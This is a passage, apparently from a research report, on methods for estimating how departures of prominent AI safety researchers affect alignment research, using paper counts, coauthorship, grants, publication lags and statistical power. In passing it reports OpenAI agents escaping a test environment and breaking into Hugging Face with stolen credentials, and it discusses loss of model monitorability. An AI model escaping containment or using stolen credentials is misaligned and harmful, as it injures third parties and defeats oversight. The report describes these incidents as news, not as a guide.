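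A central position in a coauthorship network is weak evidence that someone's departure would matter. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics communities, and the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the community labels at random. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many coauthors, which is common in such networks.

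*What holds AI safety together* covers 200 hand-picked papers by 1,815 authors. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across these papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often connected other people. Most of them had changed institutions in mid-career. This fits Sharoni's finding that people who move can help their old colleagues make new contacts. The pattern is partly automatic, though, because someone with several papers in the sample has more chances to show a second affiliation. The sample is also small. One reader pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, had alone contributed to about 185 papers.

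Long author lists distort any such network. *What holds AI safety together* gives each pair of authors on a paper with $n$ authors a weight of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. Each pair on a 26-author paper weighs only 0.2, but the paper has 325 pairs, so its total weight is 65, compared with 1 for a two-author paper. A company report can have hundreds of authors, and counting them all as the star's collaborators would make the category almost meaningless. It would be sensible to repeat the analysis without papers that have more than, say, 20 authors.

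### Grant records

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, publishes a database of its grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund also publish their grants, and governments announce their research programmes. These records can show whether outside funding for a topic rose or fell after a prominent researcher left, perhaps before any papers appear.

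*A genealogy of AI safety* collected 79 funding entries worth $763.6 million. Open Philanthropy accounts for $176.8 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $144.0 million and the Long-Term Future Fund for $6.4 million. The UK AI Security Institute accounts for $159 million and ARIA, a British government research agency, for $74 million, but some government entries are announced budgets, not payments. Payments can fall far short of promises. The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million at its launch, but the dataset records only $18.7 million in payments before the fund collapsed in 2022.

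The totals also depend on how one counts. Open Philanthropy's own annual totals add up to about $304.5 million, far more than its itemised grants do. In 2017, a single grant to OpenAI made up $30 million of the $43.2 million that Open Philanthropy gave to technical safety. The grant was for general support, which doesn't specify a topic, so the investigator can't say which research it paid for.

The largest gap is what companies spend on their own staff and computing. *A genealogy of AI safety* found only $1.04 million in itemised grants for interpretability and calculated that the topic had about 37 times as many publications as this funding would predict. This may be because companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for much of the work directly, which is a simpler explanation than the paper's, that research ran ahead of money. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its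 computing power over four years, but the dataset has no dollar figure for this and leaves it out of the total. If a company cut a team's budget after its leader left, the grant records would not show it.

Acknowledgements are another way to connect funding with research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found Open Philanthropy credited in 120 conference papers and the Long-Term Future Fund in 10. These counts miss papers that don't name their funders and projects that never led to a conference paper.

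### Company pages and staff lists

Company research pages contain reports and blog posts that never reach a conference or arXiv. An investigator has to collect these by hand, and can use the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to recover pages that have since changed or disappeared. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) started with 383 safety papers from an earlier review of mostly peer-reviewed work, then added 1,397 from the websites of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. But they left out blog posts because these usually lack useful metadata.

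If the data cover only a fixed list of organisations, they may miss the later papers of a researcher who leaves a listed company to start a new one, and the move will look like an exit from the field. The list therefore has to include every organisation that the stars and the colleagues who followed them moved to.

The rule for crediting papers to organisations also matters. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* credits Google DeepMind with 42 papers when counting only those it led, and 107 when counting every paper with a DeepMind author. MATS comes first under the stricter rule, with 48. So if a company researcher who mentors MATS fellows left and the mentoring stopped, the papers the company leads might not change much.

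Staff lists would be the best evidence of how many people work on a topic, but companies rarely publish them. An investigator can partly reconstruct them from author lists, personal websites and professional profiles. Otherwise, the numbers tend to come from former employees. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo also said that some who remained had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, so the original team's staff list would understate how much of the work continued.

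### The delay between work and publication

Papers describe work done months or years earlier. Suppose a prominent researcher leaves a team on 1 July 2024, and every project takes a year from start to paper. Before the exit, the researcher started two projects every six months, and colleagues started four without the researcher. Afterwards, the colleagues start only two every six months.

| Period | Projects colleagues start | Colleagues' papers | Departed researcher's papers |
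| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2023 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| January–June 2024 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| July–December 2024 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| January–June 2025 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| July–December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| January–June 2026 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose a team's papers come out a year after the work is done, and a researcher's departure immediately halves the colleagues' work. The team still publishes 12 papers in the year after the exit, the same number as in the year before, so the departure seems to have had no effect. Leaving out the departed researcher's own papers doesn't help, because the colleagues' papers are delayed too. Even a comparison of two years on either side would show the colleagues' papers falling from 16 to 12, a drop of 25% rather than the true 50%.

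Conference dates lag behind the research. Authors submitted their papers to NeurIPS 2024 in May and presented them in December. An investigator using conference dates to study a June 2024 exit would count these papers as later work, although the authors had finished them before the exit. Databases add a further delay. When Roytburg and Miller downloaded their list of publications in October 2025, it did not yet include the papers from ICML, which had met in July.

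The delay between research and publication varies too much for a single correction. A forum post can appear within days, while an experiment on a large model may take more than a year. The best remedy is to date papers by their first public version and report the effect separately for each six-month period after the researcher leaves.

### Work that companies don't publish

The number of papers a company publishes is the number of projects it completes multiplied by the fraction it publishes. Suppose a team completes ten projects a year, and publishes eight of them a year before its leader leaves and four a year afterward. The number of papers halves, although the team is doing as much research as before.

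There is some evidence that this could happen in alignment. Kokotajlo told Goldman that, besides the "chilling effect" on work about risks, OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment on this. Kokotajlo had resigned in April 2024 and was openly critical of OpenAI, so his account isn't enough to show how many papers the company held back. But he worked there for about two years and was in a position to notice.

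A control topic from the same company helps if the company becomes more secretive about everything, but not if managers hold back only papers on the most sensitive risks, which is what Kokotajlo described. In that case, the control topic would have to be about equally sensitive.

Secrecy can also create a false increase in output after a researcher changes employers. If a researcher moves from a company that published half of their work to a non-profit that publishes all of it, their output will seem to double even if they are no more productive than before. The field still gains, because more people can read the results.

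### Papers written with AI assistance

Paper counts have become harder to justify as a measure of human effort since 2025, because researchers rely more on language models to write code, run experiments, search the literature and draft text. Suppose ten people write ten papers in the year before an exit. Four people then leave, and the remaining six use AI tools to write one and a half papers each in the following year. The count falls by 10%, to nine papers, although the number of people working on the topic has fallen by 40%.

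A control topic removes this error only if AI tools help equally on both topics. They probably help more with experiments that mostly involve running code than with projects that depend on human participants or a new theoretical idea. Company researchers may also have access to better models than outsiders. The error is a particular problem for departures in 2024, because researchers did most of the earlier work with little help from AI tools and a growing share of the later work with it.

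Paper counts don't measure the number of researchers. The combined arXiv count in *A genealogy of AI safety* rose by 74% between 2024 and 2025, from 2,191 papers to 3,813. More people may have joined the field, or the same people may have written more. Investigators should therefore also count the distinct authors active on each topic, although some authors contribute much more than others.

The effects of AI assistance could also be mistaken for renewal. If language models help people learn an unfamiliar literature, outsiders may enter many topics more quickly, including those that recently lost a prominent researcher. Models may also give abstracts a similar style, which could shift the embeddings even if the research hasn't changed. An investigator could test for this style effect by having a model rewrite a sample of older abstracts and measuring how much their embeddings change.

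### Which source to use for which question

| Question | Main source | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the amount of published work on the topic change? | arXiv and forum posts together | Private work, and how much effort each paper took |
| Did outsiders enter? | Authors' histories in OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, checked by hand | Missing earlier papers and work published only in other languages |
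| Did people draw on different ideas? | References in citation databases and links between forum posts | Ideas that people use without citing them |
| Did the star's collaborators regroup or change topic? | Coauthorship networks, with affiliations from COMET | People who stopped publishing |
| Did outside funding change? | Grant records and acknowledgements | Company budgets and the topics that general support paid for |
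| Did the old employer drop the topic? | Archived company pages | Research that the company kept private |
| How many people still work on the topic? | Reconstructed staff lists and counts of active authors | Staff who don't appear on papers or public profiles |

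## Who has left alignment teams, and why the timing is not random

Comparing topics works best when a prominent researcher leaves for reasons unrelated to the research, as with most of the deaths in the biomedical study. Well-known departures from alignment teams rarely meet this condition. Most came within weeks of a reorganisation, a security incident or a colleague's exit, and several people left because they objected to what their employer was doing.

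### The record since 2020

OpenAI accounts for nine of the twelve entries in the table below. Some of its early researchers left to found Anthropic, citing concerns about governance, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. By May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* had counted eight recent departures of people known for their safety concerns, including both leaders of the Superalignment team. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, went to Anthropic that August and moved again six months later, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In October 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who led a policy team, had resigned.

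The 2026 departures involved more companies. Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, and Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI.

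The departures from August onwards drew far more attention. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered Jacob Coxon's departure, and *‘We need more time’* (The Indian Express, 2026) covered that of Josh Engels from Google DeepMind. OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public a few days later (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*).

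An asterisk marks people who are widely known mainly because they resigned.

| Date | Who left | Kind of exit and destination | Stated reason | What else changed | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2020 to early 2021 | Dario Amodei and others, OpenAI | Resigned and founded Anthropic | Concerns about governance | OpenAI had begun selling access to its models | Scripps News, for the reason |
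| January 2021 | Paul Christiano, OpenAI | Resigned and founded the Alignment Research Center | To do more theoretical work | Anthropic's founders had just left | His own announcement |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI | Resigned; Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever started a company | Leike: safety came second to products | OpenAI closed their team | Transformer |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, OpenAI | Resigned; Anthropic, then Thinking Machines | To focus on alignment and hands-on work | OpenAI had just replaced the head of another safety team | Obsolete and his own announcement |
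| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, OpenAI | Resigned to work independently | More independence and freedom to publish | OpenAI dissolved his team | Meyer and his own announcement |
| January 2026 | Andrea Vallone, OpenAI | Moved to Anthropic | None reported | Lawsuits and Senate hearings concerned her topic | The Decoder |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Resigned; no new employer named | Nothing specific, but wrote that values are hard to live by | A researcher left OpenAI and two co-founders left xAI that week | Entrepreneur |
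| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI | Left; no destination reported | None reported | OpenAI merged safety and research | Stan |
| August 2026 | Josh Engels*, Google DeepMind | Resigned and joined METR, which evaluates AI systems | The stakes are high and more time is needed | OpenAI's agents had broken into another company in July | The Indian Express |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon*, Anthropic | Resigned and left the industry | The companies are racing and gambling with people's lives | Company heads called for a slowdown within days | Stanciuc |
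| About 1 October 2026 | Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI | Dismissed | OpenAI: mishandled sensitive information. The three: safety work and outside contacts | OpenAI had just cancelled a model release | KJZZ |
| About 1 October 2026 | David Robinson*, OpenAI | Resigned; no new employer named | The company is not careful enough | The three dismissals | The Indian Express |

An exit and its announcement can be weeks apart. Engels left around 22 August but didn't post about it until 12 September, a few days after Coxon's post. Coxon's post therefore can't have caused his exit, though the press presented him as the next to go. The order of the last two entries is uncertain. In an essay published on 3 October, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson wrote that he had resigned "this week". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's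 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection with the dismissals.

The table also over-represents exits that made the news. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks from its models, lost two leaders in under a year. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry in July 2024 without a public announcement. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring and did not mention it on LinkedIn until three weeks later. Both men stayed at OpenAI, so a list of people who left the company would omit them.

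The asterisks matter for choosing which exits to study. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so he wouldn't count as a star on any alignment topic under a rule fixed before he resigned. Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, which is important work but not a line of research. Including people like them would dilute the results. If half the "stars" in a study had no influence on their topics, a true 20% loss for the other half would look like a 10% loss. For Engels and the three dismissed researchers, a rule fixed in advance would use their records up to the end of 2025.

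### The four premises

It is tempting to go straight from "the star left" and "the work changed" to "the exit changed the work". That inference needs four premises:

1. The timing of the exit was unrelated to where the topic was heading.
2. Nothing else that affects the topic changed at the same time.
3. The control topics were unaffected.
4. The star's own research had not already shifted.

A sudden death in biomedicine comes close to satisfying all four conditions. The alignment cases below show how each condition can fail and the direction of the resulting error. For example, if an exit causes a moderate loss of output at the old employer, the loss will look larger if something else lowers the topic's output at the same time, and smaller if something else raises it.

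### When people leave because priorities have changed

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" before he reached a breaking point. If a company reduces support for a research topic and the person leading that work resigns over it, the change in research caused the departure rather than the other way round, which economists call reverse causation.

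Non-random timing usually makes the loss from a departure look larger than it is. Suppose a team publishes 20 papers in two years, then its company cuts the computing budget and the leader resigns in protest. With the smaller budget, the team would have published 15 papers over the next two years even if the leader had stayed, but it publishes 12. If output on the control topic is unchanged, the estimated effect of the exit is −40%, but the exit itself reduced output only from 15 to 12, or 20%.

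Vallone's case shows how a before-and-after comparison can also understate the loss from a departure. In her last year at OpenAI, she led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness. Families had sued over the deaths of people who had talked to chatbots, and the US Senate had held hearings. A company in that position has strong reasons to put more people on the topic, whoever leads it. If the team published 20 papers before its leader left and 24 after, but would have published 30 had she stayed, the comparison would show a 20% gain even though her departure caused a 20% loss.

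Beliefs about the future of AI can also lead researchers both to leave and to change topics. Kokotajlo told Fortune that he left because he believed OpenAI was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and was not ready for it, and that he suspected other safety staff had left for the same reason. Researchers who share this belief but stay may drop slow theoretical projects for work that could be useful within a year or two. Work on a theoretical topic could then shrink at about the time a prominent researcher in it leaves, even if the departure did not cause the decline.

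The October 2026 dismissals show how hard it can be to tell where a research topic was heading. Korbak and Balesni worked on keeping models monitorable, so that people can still follow a model's reasoning and catch it misbehaving. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he had warned for months that this ability was being lost. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* mentions a press report on new OpenAI architectures that are harder to monitor.

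If OpenAI adopts such designs, research that relies on reading a model's reasoning may shrink or need new methods, regardless of who does it. The dismissals would then look more damaging than they were. But OpenAI said in a note of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that monitorability is a long-standing part of its research and that it still invests "significant resources" in it. If that investment is growing, it would hide some of the loss from the dismissals. Outsiders can't check either possibility because OpenAI's budgets and plans are private.

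The reasons researchers give for leaving are only limited evidence of why they left. Schulman said his departure was not due to a lack of support for alignment research, which makes reverse causation less likely in his case. But people who stay on good terms with an employer have reasons to be polite. Kokotajlo said he gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI later, and others may have chosen to keep theirs. Leaving without complaint therefore doesn't show that someone had no disagreement.

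The best reply is that priorities usually drift over months or years, while an exit happens on a single day. Someone who has long disagreed with management could easily have resigned in March or September instead of May. If output changes slowly before the exit and then drops sharply, after allowing for publication delay, gradual drift is a poor explanation of the drop. This argument is reasonable in general, but it doesn't work well for Leike because OpenAI closed his team in the same week.

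### When the company reorganises at the same moment

Heidecke left OpenAI in July 2026 as the company put its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

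The merger could bias an estimate of the effect of Heidecke's exit in either direction. Safety staff might spend more of their time preparing models for release and so write fewer papers, which would make the exit look more harmful. Or they might write more papers because they get earlier access to new models and more help from other researchers, which would make it look less harmful.

One way to isolate the effect of a reorganisation would be to study one in which the leader stayed. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team in early 2026 and moved the seven employees to other teams. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, stayed at the company as "chief futurist" but no longer led the group, so this was an exit from a post as well as a reorganisation. The team's purpose was also to promote OpenAI's mission, not mainly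 to publish research, so its papers would provide little evidence of how a merger affects a research team. An investigator who compared the topics its members worked on before and after could easily attribute the effects of the break-up to Achiam's change of job, and so overestimate how much that change mattered.

A defender of the simple comparison could reply that the departure sometimes causes the reorganisation. When Brundage resigned, OpenAI dissolved his team, which had studied how ready the company and the world were for AGI. In *AI Safety Researcher Quits OpenAI, Saying Its Trajectory Alarms Her*, Al-Sibai describes the dissolution as a result of Brundage's resignation. If that is right, the team would have survived had he stayed, and an investigator who controlled for the dissolution would remove part of the effect of his departure.

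A reorganisation is a confounder if it caused the researcher to leave, but part of the effect being estimated if the departure caused it. Stan describes Heidecke's exit as following the restructuring, which suggests that the merger is a confounder in that case. Public dates can be misleading, though, because a company may discuss a merger with its head of safety for months before announcing either the merger or the departure.

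Exits also lead to other exits. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, told her colleagues that she was leaving because of his departure and the end of the team. Counting her exit separately would enter the same decision in the data twice. The alternative is to treat her exit as part of the effect of his, which would then include the loss of her work. That seems better here because she gave his departure as a reason, but it would be wrong for two people who left over the same grievance without influencing each other.

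Dismissals may also change research by frightening the people who remain. In their open letter, the three dismissed researchers wrote that OpenAI's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* quotes the company's reply to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". If fear leads colleagues to publish less or spend less time with outside researchers, the effect of losing the three researchers will look larger than it was.

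Fear is one effect of a dismissal, but it is separate from the loss of the dismissed researchers' ideas. Whether counting it is an error depends on which effect the investigator wants to measure. A resignation to take another job would not cause this fear, so a study should not average the two kinds of exit together.

### When the control topics change too

The summer of 2026 would be a bad period for almost any comparison of research before and after a departure. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the dismissals as the latest sign of turmoil after a series of such incidents. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed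 a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown.

OpenAI also paused some training over the following weeks. On 28 September it cancelled the release of a model that had performed poorly on alignment tests, as Voice of Sikkim reports in *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

These shocks probably didn't affect all topics equally. Altman told reporters in September that OpenAI was investing more in safety, security, alignment and monitoring. If a monitoring topic had just lost a prominent researcher, and the control was a theoretical topic that got none of this money, the extra investment would hide the effect of the departure. If the theoretical topic had lost the researcher instead, and monitoring was the control, the effect would look too large.

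Training pauses are harder to assess. They could delay alignment experiments that need the newest models, making a researcher's departure from those topics look more damaging. They could also free staff and computing power for safety work, making a departure look less damaging. The effect probably differs between companies, and perhaps between teams.

A resignation can also affect the control topics directly, by drawing attention to the whole field. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public interest in AI risk rose sharply after Coxon posted his reasons for leaving Anthropic. They add that company heads increased the interest further by calling for a slowdown, so his post was not the only cause. KJZZ reports that the Hugging Face break-in had contributed to his decision to resign. The break-in therefore acted as a confounder, influencing both his exit and the attention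 that followed.

Some of that attention may eventually turn into research. Suppose a resignation reduces a topic's output by 20%, but the publicity attracts enough newcomers to raise output on every alignment topic by 10%. The treated topic then has 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 times its old output, and the control topic has 1.1 times its own. The ratio is 0.8, which measures the loss of the person but leaves out the increase that the resignation caused across the field. If the newcomers instead all join the treated topic and raise its output by 25%, it returns to its old level, and the exit seems to have had no effect.

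Coxon is an extreme case because he did no alignment research. No alignment topic lost a researcher when he left, so his departure could affect the field only through publicity. Publicity can change research, but in a very different way from a departure that makes room for outsiders.

Public resignations may put pressure on other companies too. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that AI companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", because that would make it harder to hire and keep good people. If a resignation at one company makes a rival spend more on alignment, the rival's topics are no longer a fair control, because their growth makes the loss at the first company look larger than it was.

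Departures from the control company have the opposite effect, making the estimated loss too small. An investigator studying OpenAI's dismissals might choose Google DeepMind as the control because it didn't dismiss anyone in this dispute. But its AGI safety team had just lost Engels and Bilal Chughtai, who also left over the risks of AI, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). Suppose OpenAI's output on a topic falls from 20 papers to 16, and Google DeepMind's falls from 20 to 18 because of its own departures. Dividing 16 by 18 gives an estimated fall of 11%, although OpenAI's output really fell by 20%.

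Outside organisations are no more reliable as controls. Engels went to METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack with access to OpenAI's internal records. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for that work, and he feared the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. If OpenAI did pull back, the number of METR papers that depend on access to its models might fall along with the number of OpenAI's own papers, and comparing the two would understate the loss at OpenAI.

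One answer is to use control topics far from the news, such as a branch of theory that needs no company models, though these may follow a different trend. Ending the comparison before the publicity could lead to new papers is less promising, because the effect of the exit may also take years to appear, as it did in biomedicine.

### When the star had already moved on

Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback, left in January 2021 because he wanted to do more theoretical work. A researcher who resigns to change topic has probably been losing interest in the old one for some time, so his colleagues may have had less of his attention even before he left.

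If a prominent researcher turns to other work before resigning, comparing output before and after the resignation understates the effect of losing them, because some of the loss has already happened. Suppose the researcher's colleagues write ten papers a year on a topic while the researcher is fully involved. The researcher then turns to something else and resigns a year later, and the colleagues write seven papers in the year before the resignation and seven in the year after. Comparing those two years shows no change, even though losing the researcher's attention had already reduced the colleagues' output on the topic by 30%.

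The error can also go the other way. If the whole team had followed the prominent researcher into the new subject, the old topic would have kept shrinking even if nobody had resigned, and it would be wrong to attribute the decline to the departure.

A natural alternative is to use the date when the prominent researcher left the topic, rather than the date they left the team. This works well when there is a record from the time, such as an announcement that someone else has taken over the project. It works poorly if the investigator infers the date from a fall in the number of papers, because the comparison is then certain to find a drop.

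Engels's case is less of a problem, although his work may also change. At METR he plans to study where misalignment comes from in training and whether current methods prevent it well enough. He announced these plans after leaving Google DeepMind, so they don't show that he had already stopped his earlier work there. To check, an investigator would need to look at what he started in his last year at the company.

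### How far the remedies go

The most direct remedy is to study only people who left for health or family reasons. An illness or a move to care for a parent is unlikely to depend on how a research topic is doing, so these exits are the closest substitute for a sudden death. No entry in the table has such a reason. Some less famous researchers must have left for these reasons, but people also cite "family reasons" to be polite about a dispute, and investigators can't ask for medical records. They would need independent evidence, such as a period of leave before the exit.

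Even when someone leaves for an apparently personal reason, the departure can coincide with a change at work. Candela said he left Preparedness because he had spent years in management and wanted to build things again, and had become an intern on a healthcare team. An OpenAI spokesperson also told Obsolete that the company had recently restructured its safety organisation, and that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

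Departures at the end of a fixed term might be more useful than departures for personal reasons, because the date is set in advance and can't be a reaction to recent events. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee that oversees safety governance, rotates its leadership every year. That committee doesn't run a research programme, but a research team that rotated its leaders in the same way would provide a much cleaner test than a resignation. The successor would usually know about the handover in advance, however, so the test would only show what happens after a planned exit.

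A merger, a training pause or a stricter publication policy often affects every team in a company, so comparing two topics within the same company would largely cancel out its effect. But when a team breaks up, its members often move to a related team. Suppose the topic that lost its leader falls from 20 papers to 14, while the control topic rises from 20 to 23 because some of the staff moved there. The comparison gives 14/23, a 39% loss, when the real loss is 30%. By contrast, fear after a dismissal may make the control team publish less too, and the comparison would then understate the loss.

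Comparing output both within the company and against other companies makes sense because the two comparisons have different weaknesses. If output on the topic falls relative to both, neither a company-wide change nor a shift of staff between teams is likely to fully explain the decline. A cut aimed at that one topic would still produce the same pattern.

The usual check for reverse causation is to look at trends before the exit. If a topic was already declining faster than its controls, the exit can't be the only cause. But a flat trend can be misleading in alignment, because papers come out so long after the decisions that led to them. Suppose a company cuts a team's computing resources in November 2023, the leader resigns over it in May 2024, and papers take a year to appear. The team's output stays level until November 2024, six months after the exit, and then falls, which is the pattern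 one would expect if the exit had caused the decline.

The check would be more useful if it included job advertisements, forum posts and project start dates, which respond to a change of priorities faster than papers do. If a company stopped advertising jobs on a topic six months before the researcher leading that work resigned, the topic was probably already losing support. A fall in the leader's own activity is harder to interpret, because someone who has decided to go may start fewer projects before leaving. In that case, the decline is an early effect of the departure, and an investigator who subtracts it will underestimate the loss.

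A matched comparison can also compare people instead of topics. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* did this for AI researchers who moved from universities to companies. It found that researchers whose work had more impact, and those who worked on deep learning, were more likely to move. It then used difference-in-differences to compare them with researchers who stayed, and found that citations rose after researchers moved, but the rise faded.

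The first finding shows why the matching is necessary. Deep learning was growing so quickly that people in the field would have gained citations wherever they worked, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have made that gain look like an effect of the move. The second finding shows that the answer can depend on when the data end, since a study that stopped after the initial rise would have missed the fade.

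The study measures the influence of researchers who moved from a university to a company, not what happened to their topic at the university, so it does not directly test the effects of alignment departures. A fall in citations could mean that the work had become less useful or that the company published less of it. The study also compares people using recorded information such as subject and past citations, but the reasons for leaving an alignment team are often private.

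A good match for Leike would be someone who led a team of similar size and standing, had also run short of computing power and fallen out with management, but stayed. Outsiders would have little chance of finding that person. Agreement about the risks is not enough to identify a match either. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, but he stayed in his job.

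## What a handful of departures can and cannot show

The number of papers on a topic varies from year to year by chance, even when a prominent researcher leaves for reasons unconnected with the work. With only a few departures, this variation can easily hide an effect as large as the 8.6% rise in biomedicine, or look like a large effect when there is none.

### How large an effect one exit could reveal

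Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, where the test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect.

Suppose non-collaborators publish 40 papers on a topic in the year before a star's exit and 40 in the year after. The papers arrive as a Poisson process, which means independently and at a steady average rate, and the investigator knows exactly how the topic would have grown without the exit. The calculation is then:

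1. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the logarithm of a count of about 40 has a variance of about 1/40.
2. The change is the difference between two such logarithms, so the variances add, and the standard error is √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 0.22.
3. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of this, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total.
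4. 2.80 × 0.2236 ≈ 0.626, and e^0.626 ≈ 1.87, a rise of 87%.

Data from one exit can therefore reliably reveal only a near doubling of papers on the topic. Averaging over $n$ independent exits divides the standard error by $\sqrt{n}$. The last column below uses an assumed variance of five times the Poisson value, because one project or fellowship programme often produces several papers at once.

| Independent exits | Smallest detectable rise, Poisson | Smallest detectable rise, five times the variance |
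| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 87% | 306% |
| 10 | 22% | 56% |
| 58 | 8.6% | 20% |
| 290 | 3.7% | 8.6% |

A factor of five may not be pessimistic. Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 deaths, and their estimate for non-collaborators' papers had a standard error of 0.029. That implies noise of 0.029 × √452 ≈ 0.62 per death, nearly three times the 0.22 in the example. The comparison is rough because their subfields and time periods were different. But with that much noise, a study would need about 440 exits to detect an 8.6% rise, which is close to the 452 deaths they studied.

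Alignment has had far fewer than 440 exits, and even 21 would be a large sample. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* studied 21 sudden deaths of star scientists, comparing their collaborators' networks over the five years before and after. With 21 independent exits and Poisson noise, the smallest detectable rise in the example would be about 15%.

The collaborators' decline in biomedicine was larger, at 20.7%, but a star's collaborators usually write fewer papers than everyone else. If they wrote ten a year, detecting a fall of that size would take about 29 independent exits, even if the noise were only Poisson.

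In practice, the investigator also has to estimate the control trend. With a single control topic of the same size, the comparison uses four noisy counts instead of two, and the smallest rise detectable after one departure goes up from 87% to 143%. Counting papers for two years before and after the departure, instead of one, would lower the original 87% to 56%, but a longer period leaves more time for reorganisations and other departures to affect the topic.

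Low power also makes significant results misleading. If one exit truly causes a rise of 8.6%, the test in the example has only about a 7% chance of a significant result. An estimate is significant only if it is a rise of at least 55% or a fall of at least 35%, so any significant rise would be more than six times the true one. About one significant result in seven would wrongly show a fall.

We can also conclude little from a result that isn't significant. If the count stays at exactly 40, the 95% interval still runs from a 35% fall to a 55% rise, so it would be a mistake to report that the departure changed nothing.

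### Departures from one team in one month

These calculations assume that departures are independent, but people who leave one team in the same month often leave over the same dispute, and they leave behind the same colleagues, budget and publication rules. If the company then restricts what the team can publish, published work on all their topics will decline together, and the investigator will have observed only one event.

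If any two exits have a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors in their estimated effects, then $n$ exits are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With five exits and a correlation of 0.9, this is 5/4.6, or about 1.1. An investigator who counted them as five would calculate a standard error of 0.10 when the real one is about 0.21, and would find a "significant" effect about 36% of the time when there was none.

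Even if the correlation were only 0.3, the nine OpenAI entries in the record of departures would provide less information than three independent exits. Nobody knows the true correlation, and nine exits are too few to estimate it well.

Exits from different companies can also be related, since they may share control topics or follow the same news. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that clustering by star doesn't account for discoveries and tools that spread between the subfields of different stars. This is probably a bigger problem in alignment than in biomedicine, because a new alignment method can reach most topics within a year.

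### Ranking the topic against its controls

Standard methods can fail badly when only one or two topics have lost a prominent researcher. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated data with no effect, 100 control units and a few treated ones. A test that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them 84% of the time with one treated unit, 35% with two and 15% with five. With one treated unit, the regression fits that unit perfectly, so the usual formula treats that unit's noise as zero.

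The alternative is to learn about the noise from the control topics. The simplest version is a placebo ranking:

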